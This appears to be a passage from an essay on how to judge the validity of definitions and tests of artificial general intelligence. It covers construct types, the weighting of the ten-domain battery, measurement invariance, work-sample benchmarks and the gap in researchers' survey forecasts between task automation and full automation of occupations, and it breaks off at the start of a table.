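| Forecasting Research Institute | A system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | A majority of a panel agrees that AGI exists |
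| Hendrycks and colleagues | A system has the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Ten-part test battery |
| Chollet | A system acquires new skills efficiently | Unfamiliar puzzles and games |

People who agree on the systematised concept can still disagree about the procedure. Under Nilsson's test, one judge might count occupations and another might count workers, and they would also need to choose who decides whether a machine's work is acceptable. At the fourth level, scores can differ even when the set of tasks is fixed, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

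*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes that researchers write out the second level as a "concept spec", a structured description with slots to fill in. For human-level AI, the slots might include the comparison group, the tasks and the permitted cost. A researcher who entered "human workers" as the comparison group would soon see that the entry needed more detail.

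### Reflective and formative constructs

Wallach and colleagues say that a systematised concept must explain whether the concept causes what researchers observe or is defined by it. Psychologists call a construct reflective in the first case and formative in the second.

Extraversion is a reflective construct, because psychologists assume that being extraverted makes people answer a questionnaire in certain ways. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the relationship as

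*Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ*

where *Xᵢ* is a person's answer to question *i* and *ξ* is how extraverted the person really is. The number *λᵢ* gives the strength of the link between the two, *αᵢ* is the question's baseline and *εᵢ* is noise.

Socioeconomic status is a formative construct. Researchers build it from income, education and occupation, for instance as a weighted sum:

*C = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃X₃*

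A pay rise increases someone's status on this index, but the status does not cause the pay rise. Nilsson's fraction of jobs works the same way. When machines learn to translate acceptably, the fraction goes up by translators' share of jobs, whether or not one general ability explains what the machines can do.

The distinction affects what counts as a mistake. Removing one question from an extraversion test makes the test slightly less precise, but removing education from an index of status changes what the index measures. Likewise, two judges applying OpenAI's charter are using different indexes if one includes nurses and the other leaves them out.

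Weights matter for the same reason. Sühr and colleagues report that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, and they see no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence.

The battery used by Hendrycks and colleagues can be read as a set of symptoms of underlying mental abilities, which makes it reflective, or as a checklist of ten things an educated adult can do, which makes it formative. On the formative reading, the causal condition that Borsboom and his co-authors set does not apply to the total score.

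Even when a reflective model succeeds, a variable that explains differences between people need not describe a process inside any one of them, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden discuss in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Finding a single factor that explained why some AI models outscore others would therefore not establish that Astra contains a general intelligence.

### The argument from the missing instance

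*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template for evaluations of AI: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For AGI, there are no agreed instances to put into the template. The population is unclear too, since future systems may work quite differently from present ones. Someone who thinks this makes it impossible to judge a test for AGI could argue as follows:

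1. A test for AGI is valid only if its verdicts match the facts about which systems are AGI.
2. The only way to find out whether they match is to try the test on systems whose status people already know.
3. Nobody knows of a system that is AGI.
4. Therefore, nobody can find out whether a test for AGI is valid.

Premise 1 assumes there is a fact for the test to match, which is reasonable if the construct is reflective. If the construct is formative, the definition determines which systems qualify, and the only open question is whether someone has applied it correctly.

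Premise 2 is too strong, because it would rule out most of psychology. Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validation for cases in which no available standard is fully adequate. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's schoolwork.

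Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the thermometer. People originally judged heat by touch. They then noticed that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter, that different observers agreed on the reading, and that samples of one material always melted at nearly the same point on the scale. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why. People came to trust the thermometer more than the sense of touch they had first used to check it.

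The inventors of the thermometer had no perfect standard, but they had plenty of hot and cold objects to measure. Binet had no perfect standard either, but he had plenty of children to test. AGI researchers lack both a perfect standard and agreed cases at the top of the scale. Even in psychology, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

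Premise 3 leaves out negative cases. Everyone agrees that a pocket calculator is not AGI, so a definition that includes it must be wrong. People are also a positive case of general intelligence, though not an artificial one. A well-educated adult should pass the test battery that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but no person would qualify as a Competent AGI under the DeepMind scheme by Morris and colleagues. Morris and colleagues may accept a standard that no individual meets, but "human-level" would be a misleading name for it.

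The conclusion is therefore too strong, but it is partly right. Researchers can reject a definition that gets easy cases wrong, but they cannot check whether it correctly classifies systems near the threshold, where most of the disputes will be.

### What content, theory and present systems can show

Readers can inspect the wording of a definition before any system is built. They can object, for example, if a definition of general intelligence never mentions learning. But they can only find omissions this way, and a definition with no obvious gap could still lead to a bad test.

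Theory might help fill in what the wording leaves out. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general factor called *g*. If machine abilities were correlated in the same way, a few tests could stand in for the rest. However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount the criticism that a common cause is only one possible explanation of the pattern, even in people. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan described a related problem in 1964: a good theory needs good concepts, but researchers need a good theory to find those concepts. He thought researchers could get around this by improving each in turn, a process that is still at an early stage for AGI.

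Current AI systems have many test scores, but it is uncertain what the scores mean. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human intelligence test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse.

They would first check for measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both groups. Formally,

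*F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)*

where *F* is the distribution of test scores *X*, *ξ* is the true level of the trait and *g* now stands for a group, such as language models. The equation says that among test-takers with the same level of the trait, belonging to the group makes no difference to the scores. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the trait is different in the two groups.

Without this check, a resemblance can be misleading. Personality questionnaires reverse the wording of some questions, so a model that gives the same answer every time can have an average score close to the human average. A researcher who compared only the averages might conclude that the model had a human-like personality.

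Researchers can check whether a test works the same way across the thousands of language models available, but the result might not hold for a later system with a different design. Similarly, a mercury thermometer is reliable in ordinary weather but stops working at about −39 °C, when the mercury freezes. Someone who had used it only on mild days would have no reason to expect this.

### Whether there is anything to be valid about

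A more radical objection is that even observing a future system could not show which definition of AGI is right. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described certain concepts, including art and democracy, as essentially contested. People use these concepts to praise things, and each concept has several components. People who weigh the components differently can argue reasonably without ever agreeing.

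Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar case about AGI. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning it both describes and evaluates, and they attribute the lack of a common definition to conflicting values. If they are right, someone who insists on physical skill and someone who cares only about research mathematics may disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if both know all the facts about it.

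This is persuasive about the choice between definitions, but it doesn't make every definition acceptable. Political scientists who disagree about democracy can still ask whether an index measures the version its author chose. Adcock and Collier add that the background concept limits the choice, since a researcher who strays too far from a word's usual meaning will confuse readers or lose their attention. Gallie himself thought the parties to such a dispute share an exemplar. For AGI, the obvious exemplar is the human mind, though people disagree about which of its features a machine has to match.

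AGI could also be defined purely by stipulation. If a company says that it will call a system AGI when it scores 90% on the company's own test, the statement cannot be false. Edwin Boring described human intelligence in a similar way in 1923: "Intelligence is what the tests test". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see some of this attitude in the DeepMind scheme, which Morris and colleagues say they want to serve as a common language for comparing models. But the scheme is not neutral. Morris and colleagues reject definitions based on economic value alone because people value other things too, which is a judgement about what AI should be for.

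One can test whether a definition is only a stipulation by replacing "AGI" with an invented label, such as "Level 7". The company's announcement would then lose most of its interest, because readers care about AGI for what they expect it to be able to do. A score of 90% on the company's test may not be good evidence that the system can do those things. Questions of validity therefore still arise, because readers can draw a wrong conclusion from a stipulation that cannot itself be wrong.

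People can also judge whether a stipulated definition suits its purpose. Starting adulthood at 18 is a convention, but critics could still explain why 40 would be a bad voting age without settling what maturity is. Judging a definition by what people do with it is close to Messick's view. It also lets people defend formative definitions without relying on a hidden cause.

HLMI is a poor guide for a government deciding when to expand unemployment benefits, because its definition ignores whether employers have adopted the machines. The 15% growth rule is not much better, since a boom in output does not show who has lost work. But an AI company deciding when to protect its models against theft has good reason to ignore adoption, because a thief could use a capable model that the company had never released.

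Judging definitions by purpose is difficult because people disagree about purposes too, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to large corporations alone choosing them. The judgement also requires a prediction. Suppose a company decides to tighten security once it has an automated coder, because it expects such a system to speed up AI research enormously. If the slow part of research turns out to be deciding which experiments to run, the company will have acted too early. Wallach and colleagues say the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes, but the best evidence about an automated coder's effect on research may come only after somebody has built one.

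## Does a definition cover the ability it names?

Content validity is how fully and fairly the parts of a measure cover the construct. A measure can leave out part of the construct, as a driving test does if it never includes a motorway. It can also be affected by something irrelevant, as when a written driving test uses difficult legal English and some good drivers fail because they read slowly. Psychologists call these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, respectively.

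Tests of AI can leave out part of the ability they name, and they can also measure something irrelevant to it. Walsh objected that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of human intelligence, and he told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) are more concerned with the second problem. They argue that an intelligence test must be novel to whoever takes it, ideally so novel that test-takers don't know what type of question is coming. A model that has trained on thousands of similar questions can score highly through what they call achievement or expertise.

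To check coverage, test developers usually start from a specification, which lists the areas a test should include and how much of the test each should take up. They then ask experts to rate the items. One common summary is the content validity ratio:

*CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)*

*N* is the number of experts and *n* is how many of them call the item essential. If nine out of ten do, the ratio is 0.8, and if only five do, it is zero. Ratings like these are good for finding irrelevant items but worse for finding gaps, because experts rate only the items they are given. To find a gap, someone has to compare the items with the specification, which may itself be incomplete.

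AI researchers often skip this work. Bean and colleagues (2025) also looked for validation in their review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found many contested or missing definitions. According to Branford and Kraft, they found that developers reported no validation for slightly under half of the benchmarks, neither a written rationale nor empirical evidence. A contested definition is forgivable, since every definition of intelligence is contested, but when developers don't give even a rationale, readers have no argument to check.

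### Ten domains borrowed from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues took their specification from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. For over a century, psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges these findings in three levels, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

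A standard table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
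| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
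| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, which some later papers still quote. GPT-5 scored lowest on long-term memory storage, one of four domains where GPT-4 scored zero. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models, so the 57% score is for a model from 2025, and Astra has no official score.

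The definition is a list of task descriptions with examples, but has no fixed set of questions. Assessors choose the best tests available at the time and may grade the answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. The definition is therefore harder to game than a single benchmark, but two assessors can give the same system different scores.

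One advantage of the list as a specification is that psychologists had settled most of its structure before anyone argued about language models. Aguilera Briones points out that a developer cannot quietly narrow the ten domains after seeing where its system does well. But a century of research on people does not support the new decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, that their knowledge questions are selective, and that they leave out bodily skill on purpose.

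Some of the items look irrelevant. Within the ten domains, moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, the same as planning, and the quality and responsiveness of the system's speaking voice are worth three. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors", and a pleasant voice doesn't seem to fit that aim. A panel of experts rating each item might well have removed it.

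### Whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its average is 90%, so it seems close to human level by that measure, but it fails if every domain must reach a minimum score. The table compares it with a more even system and with GPT-5.

| Rule for combining the domains | Nine at 100%, one at 0% | All ten at 85% | GPT-5 |
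| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 90% | 85% | 57% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the tenth root) | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 85% | 0% |

The uneven system ranks above the even one under the first rule and below it under the other two. Only the uneven system would count as AGI if the pass mark were 90% on the average, and only the even system would if it were 80% in every domain.

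Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem in their official verdict, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI and no system can average 100% with a weak domain. They also warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. But people naturally use the total to measure progress. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say the framework suggests that we are already halfway to AGI. In the same essay, Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A system could reach 95% with half marks in one domain, so he is forecasting something easier than AGI as his own paper defines it.

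Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets strong domains compensate for a missing one. He replaces the average with a family of means:

*AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)*

The *s* values are the ten domain scores, and *p* controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and for very negative *p* it is close to the lowest score. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

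The exact figures are sensitive to how zeros are handled. A zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a mean of 16%. Substituting 1% instead would raise it to about 39%. Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support because there is no reason a percentage on one puzzle test should match a percentage on a ten-part battery.

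His underlying argument, that human abilities depend on one another, is better. A severe weakness in working memory, for example, also limits reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a mind to an engine held back by its worst part. But some people with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and few would say they lack general intelligence. So whether a score of zero for memory storage should rule a system out depends partly on whether the definition is meant to cover intelligence or the ability to function independently.

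### Why each domain counts for a tenth

Hendrycks and colleagues give the domains equal weight "to prioritize breadth", and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. With equal weights, how much an ability counts depends on how the abilities are divided into domains. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubles its weight. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

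Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls equal weighting a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. He objects that a slow system can still learn, while a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He proposes setting each weight by

*w = λg + (1 − λ)s*

where *g* is how closely the ability tracks general intelligence in people, *s* is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it, and *λ* is between 0.6 and 0.9. His illustrative weights run from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed.

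Those weights give GPT-5 about 64% when applied to the published scores. This is an odd result for a paper that criticizes systems for lacking memory, and it occurs because Reynolds gives memory storage a weight of only 7%, less than it had under equal weighting. Statistics about people may be a poor guide here because they reflect how much people differ, so an ability that almost everyone has can look unimportant even if losing it would be disastrous.

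Reynolds would eventually replace such weights with ones from experiments on AI systems, for example by impairing one ability and measuring how far the others fall. That would show which abilities the others depend on but not which ones people care about, so an employer and a psychologist could still want different weights. GPT-5 scores below 100% under any of these choices, so the official verdict doesn't change, but whether it is "halfway" to AGI depends on which weights are used.

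### Human tests taken by machines

A well-chosen domain can still have a bad test. Sühr and colleagues argue that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and that its scores may mean something different for a language model. We lack evidence that such tests measure the same thing in people and models, a property called measurement invariance.

A memory test shows how invariance could fail. Psychologists can learn something about a person's working memory from how many digits the person can repeat, because repeating more than a handful is hard. A language model may simply copy the digits from its input. The same score would then come from a different process and might predict little about how well the model does on harder memory tasks.

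Researchers can test for this by giving the same items to many people and many models, estimating how strongly each item reflects the trait in each group, and comparing the estimates. A weaker form of invariance requires only that these strengths match, and allows some items to be harder for one group overall. Many language models share training data or descend from the same parent model, so a thousand models may provide much less independent evidence than a thousand people.

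Sühr and colleagues also raise a separate, deeper problem. Even if the items behaved similarly for humans and AI, the trait might not carry over to AI, because psychologists developed their theory by studying humans, who have bodies and social lives. They want researchers to design tests for AI from the start.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not address measurement invariance directly. Their best defence is to treat the ten domains as a checklist of what a well-educated adult can do, which a system can meet by any process. On this reading, Olawale Salaudeen, an author of both papers, is not contradicting himself. But Hendrycks and colleagues claim more than a checklist would support. They say they investigate whether systems possess the "underlying" narrow abilities that people have, and they describe low scores as defects in cognitive machinery. Those claims need evidence that the tests work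 the same way in machines as in people.

The checklist reading also makes workarounds harder to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues complain of "capability contortions", in which developers use very long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory and search engines to make up for unreliable recall. A system that looks up the right answer has succeeded if only the result matters, but if the score is supposed to reflect the system's own memory, the search engine is an irrelevant influence on that score.

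### From a test score to a job

Suppose researchers did establish that a battery measures reasoning in machines. An employer would still need several more steps to conclude that a product built on the model could do legal research. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step may not be good evidence for the whole chain:

*Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)*

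*Warr* means that evidence supports an inference well enough for its intended use. One study might justify the inference from a test score to a model's performance on similar legal questions. Another might justify the inference from a product's draft memos to their quality after lawyers have reviewed them. These inferences cannot be chained together, because the first is about a model answering questions and the second starts from memos written by a product.

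Reynolds calls an inference "projectible" if the evidence warrants extending it to a specified set of new cases. Success on a legal test fits the description "good at legal reasoning", but it also fits "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". Both descriptions imply success on every question in the test, but only the first implies success on a lawyer's request that requires finding current law. More questions of the same kind would not show which description is right. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations on the basis of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

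One response is to shorten the chain by testing systems on paid work, as OpenAI did in 2025 with GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy, focusing on jobs done mostly at a computer, and had experienced professionals write tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The specification is easy to inspect, but it again uses equal weighting, with the same number of tasks for every occupation, so concierges count as much as lawyers.

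The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety (where Hendrycks works) and Scale AI released the same year, samples 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including architecture, animation and game development. In the first results from each test, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the freelance projects. Someone who defined AGI as the ability to do remote work could have called it nearly half achieved or barely begun, depending on which test they used. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the two tests.

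More recent results come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the test gives two models the same task, has a third model, Gemini 3 Pro, pick the better output, and converts the results into Elo ratings. The same article lists GPT-5.2 at 1428 and GLM-4.7 at 1185. On the usual Elo scale, that 243-point gap means the stronger model should win about 80% of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 was leading with 1785. These comparisons include no human work, so they cannot show whether any of the models is as good as an accountant. The ratings could also reflect irrelevant qualities, for instance if the judge prefers attractive formatting to correct figures.

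Both kinds of work sample leave out physical jobs, which the survey definitions HLMI and FAOL include. The samples also leave out much office work, such as persuading a colleague, noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing, or managing a project for a year. Because GDPval supplies the instructions and files at the start of each task, a system with no long-term memory could do well on it, even though an employer would soon notice the problem.

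## Do different definitions give the same date?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave very different first results, but they could still measure the same ability if one is harder. If models that do better on one also do better on the other, that is evidence of *convergent validity*, which means that measures of the same construct agree. Measures of different constructs should differ, which is called *discriminant validity*. If a test of office work ranked models in the same order as a spelling test, people would wonder whether it measured anything more than spelling.

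Forecasters want to know when a system will qualify. Even if two tests rank every model in the same order, models can reach the pass mark on one test years before they reach it on the other.

### Separating the ability from the method

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both kinds of validity at once. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The numbers below are invented. The traits are a model's office skill and its learning speed, and the methods are an automated test and ratings by human supervisors.

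| | Office skill, test | Learning speed, test | Office skill, ratings | Learning speed, ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office skill, test | 0.90 | | | |
| Learning speed, test | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Office skill, ratings | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.80 | |
| Learning speed, ratings | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The diagonal shows each measure's reliability. The correlations between the two measures of office skill (0.45) and between the two measures of learning speed (0.40) are the evidence for convergent validity. Both are higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.30 and 0.25), as they should be.

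But both are lower than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.70 and 0.65). Models that do well on one automated test do well on the other, and supervisors who like a model rate it highly on everything. A researcher who used only automated tests would have seen the 0.70 correlation and might have concluded that office skill and learning speed are nearly the same ability.

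Two definitions of AGI should agree only if they are meant to describe the same thing. Aguilera Briones says the DeepMind levels, the ten-domain battery and Chollet's learning efficiency are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. If so, a low correlation between them would be evidence that they measure different things (discriminant validity).

Aguilera Briones also examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. Under the economic definitions, the evidence was inconclusive because nobody had shown that the systems could replace workers. The definitions could disagree in this way even if they measured the same quantity, just as pass marks of 50% and 90% on the same exam can give different verdicts.

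Researchers can fill a matrix like this with the scores of current systems, though not with AGIs. They can also do something similar with people's forecasts under different wordings.

### What the scores of present systems have in common

Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models which did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The pattern fitted a general factor like the *g* that psychologists find in people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on a similar pattern for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

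Gignac and Szodorai describe AGI as a reflection of this shared variance. Their definition differs from those with a pass mark, because a general factor only describes how models differ from one another. A group of models that all performed worse than a ten-year-old could still have a strong general factor.

It is also unclear what the factor measures. Ilić and Gignac suggest that models may differ in how efficiently they process information, but they leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or achievement acquired through training. They found that models with more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. Some of the correlation between test scores could therefore arise because larger models tend to do better across the tests.

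Training choices are another possible explanation, since developers know which tests get attention and can train for several of them at once. Reynolds also warns that evidence that seems independent may not be if it comes from shared data or a shared parent model, so ten benchmarks that agree may be much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations. Burnell and colleagues reported in 2023 that three factors explained the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. These factors related differently to a model's size and to whether it had been trained to follow instructions.

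These explanations make different predictions about a task that no developer has trained for, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen with a robot body. A system with high general ability should learn the task quickly. If the factor mostly comes from training for popular tests, the index could rise for years with little improvement at the task. Developers could investigate by training models of the same size on deliberately different material, but few others could afford this with the largest models.

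### Why perfect correlation leaves the dates apart

Suppose one index does capture every ability that matters. It now stands at *I* and rises by *g* points a year. A system meets one definition when the index reaches *T₁* and a stricter definition when it reaches *T₂*. The waiting times are

*t₁ = (T₁ − I) / g* and *t₂ = (T₂ − I) / g*

and the gap between them is

*t₂ − t₁ = (T₂ − T₁) / g*

The two definitions are perfectly correlated by assumption, since both depend on the same index, but the formula doesn't include that correlation, and the gap between their dates can be any size. If the thresholds are 30 points apart, the gap is two years when the index rises by 15 points a year and six years when it rises by 5.

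Some definitions also require people to be using the system. If only the stricter definition does, the gap becomes

*t₂ − t₁ = (T₂ − T₁) / g + L*

where *L* is the time between building a capable system and putting it to use. With a lag of four years, the gaps in the example grow to six and ten years.

If growth is uneven, *g* is the average rate between the two thresholds, so the gap depends on how fast growth is after a system meets the easier definition. People who agree on both definitions can therefore disagree about how far apart their dates will be. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research should expect systems to meet both definitions in quick succession, while someone who expects progress to stall should expect years in which AGI has arrived under one definition but not the other.

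For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the American labour market. Performance rose broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

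That is about 8 points a year. At that pace, models would reach 80% around the end of 2026 and 90% in early 2028, so two definitions with those pass marks would be met about fifteen months apart. The pace must eventually slow because success cannot exceed 100%, and going from 90% to 99% could take much longer than the rate so far suggests.

Mertens and colleagues project 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue. Even the low end of that range would meet a pass mark of 85%, but the high end would fall short of 98%. These figures are for work of "minimally sufficient quality". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires better work than a 90th-percentile professional produces, so its date could be much later even for the same tasks.

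### One survey, two wordings

Researchers' answers to the AI Impacts survey conflict with the logic of its two definitions. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI, 1,714 answers) and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than workers (FAOL, 774 answers).

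The survey also randomly split participants by question format. Half saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each. The other half saw fixed numbers of years and gave the probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

The gap has appeared in every round. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest round, which took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its dates.

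| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

A gap in this direction is hard to justify from the definitions' wording. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, HLMI implies FAOL but not the reverse, so FAOL should come at the same time or earlier. In the formula, the threshold for FAOL is the same as the one for HLMI or lower, so no rate of progress can produce the dates in the table.

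Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They mention that only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but that difference seems far too small to explain the gap on its own. Among people asked about fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%. If the two milestones were the same and only the assumption separated the answers, respondents would have to think a disruption that prevented automation was at least 80% likely. Yet Portfolio reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave only a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Lesser disasters could also stop research, but they would have to be very likely to explain the gap.

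The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, people estimated dates for four specific occupations and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate, such as priest, will probably give a later date for "all occupations". The HLMI group did not have to name the hardest task. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some HLMI respondents to name one before they give a date.

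Another possibility, considered in the commentary *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, is that respondents expected people to keep AI out of some jobs. The instructions told them to ignore adoption, but that may be harder when the question asks about occupations rather than tasks, since governments license surgeons and unions represent truck drivers. The commentary also questions whether respondents really believed that machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations without automating everything else.

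### Wording matters more than question format

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw medians from the 2023 survey, before any curve fitting. They form a small grid, with the definitions as traits and the question formats as methods.

| | Fixed probabilities: years until a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
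| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| FAOL | 70 | 2% |

The question format has a substantial effect. The median respondent who saw fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent who saw fixed years gave it 30%. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away under one format and 34 under the other. But the wording has a larger effect, which appears under both formats.

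The grid contains medians rather than the correlations used in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. No respondent answered both the HLMI and the FAOL question or saw both formats, so the survey can't show whether people who expect HLMI early also expect FAOL early. If they do, which is quite possible, the two questions would have high convergent validity as measures of optimism about AI even though they give dates half a century apart.

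Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, which is some reason to trust the HLMI date more. But these were estimates for single fields, and the last field to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

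The FAOL date also looks more precise than it is. Adamczewski found two camps of opinion about FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one that thought it almost certain and one that thought it almost impossible. The average curve passes 50% in the early twenty-second century largely because it lies between the two camps, not because many people expected FAOL around then. When he re-ran the original method, the HLMI and FAOL curves reached 20% in 2031 and 2051, but 80% in 2110 and 2843, though 2843 should not be treated as a real prediction.

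Adamczewski suggests, with only moderate confidence, combining the answers to the two questions, and his preferred method gives a 50% chance by 2073. This makes sense if HLMI and FAOL describe the same event and the answers differ because of error. If respondents had two events in mind, the combined date would be misleading because it wouldn't be a forecast for either one. He also found that reports of the survey mention the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which makes researchers sound more confident of early automation than they are.

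### Disagreement about words and disagreement about the world

The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions for two other definitions, "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests. The table compares the forecast dates for both with those from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Definition | Who answered | When | Median or 50% date |
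| --- | --- | --- | --- |
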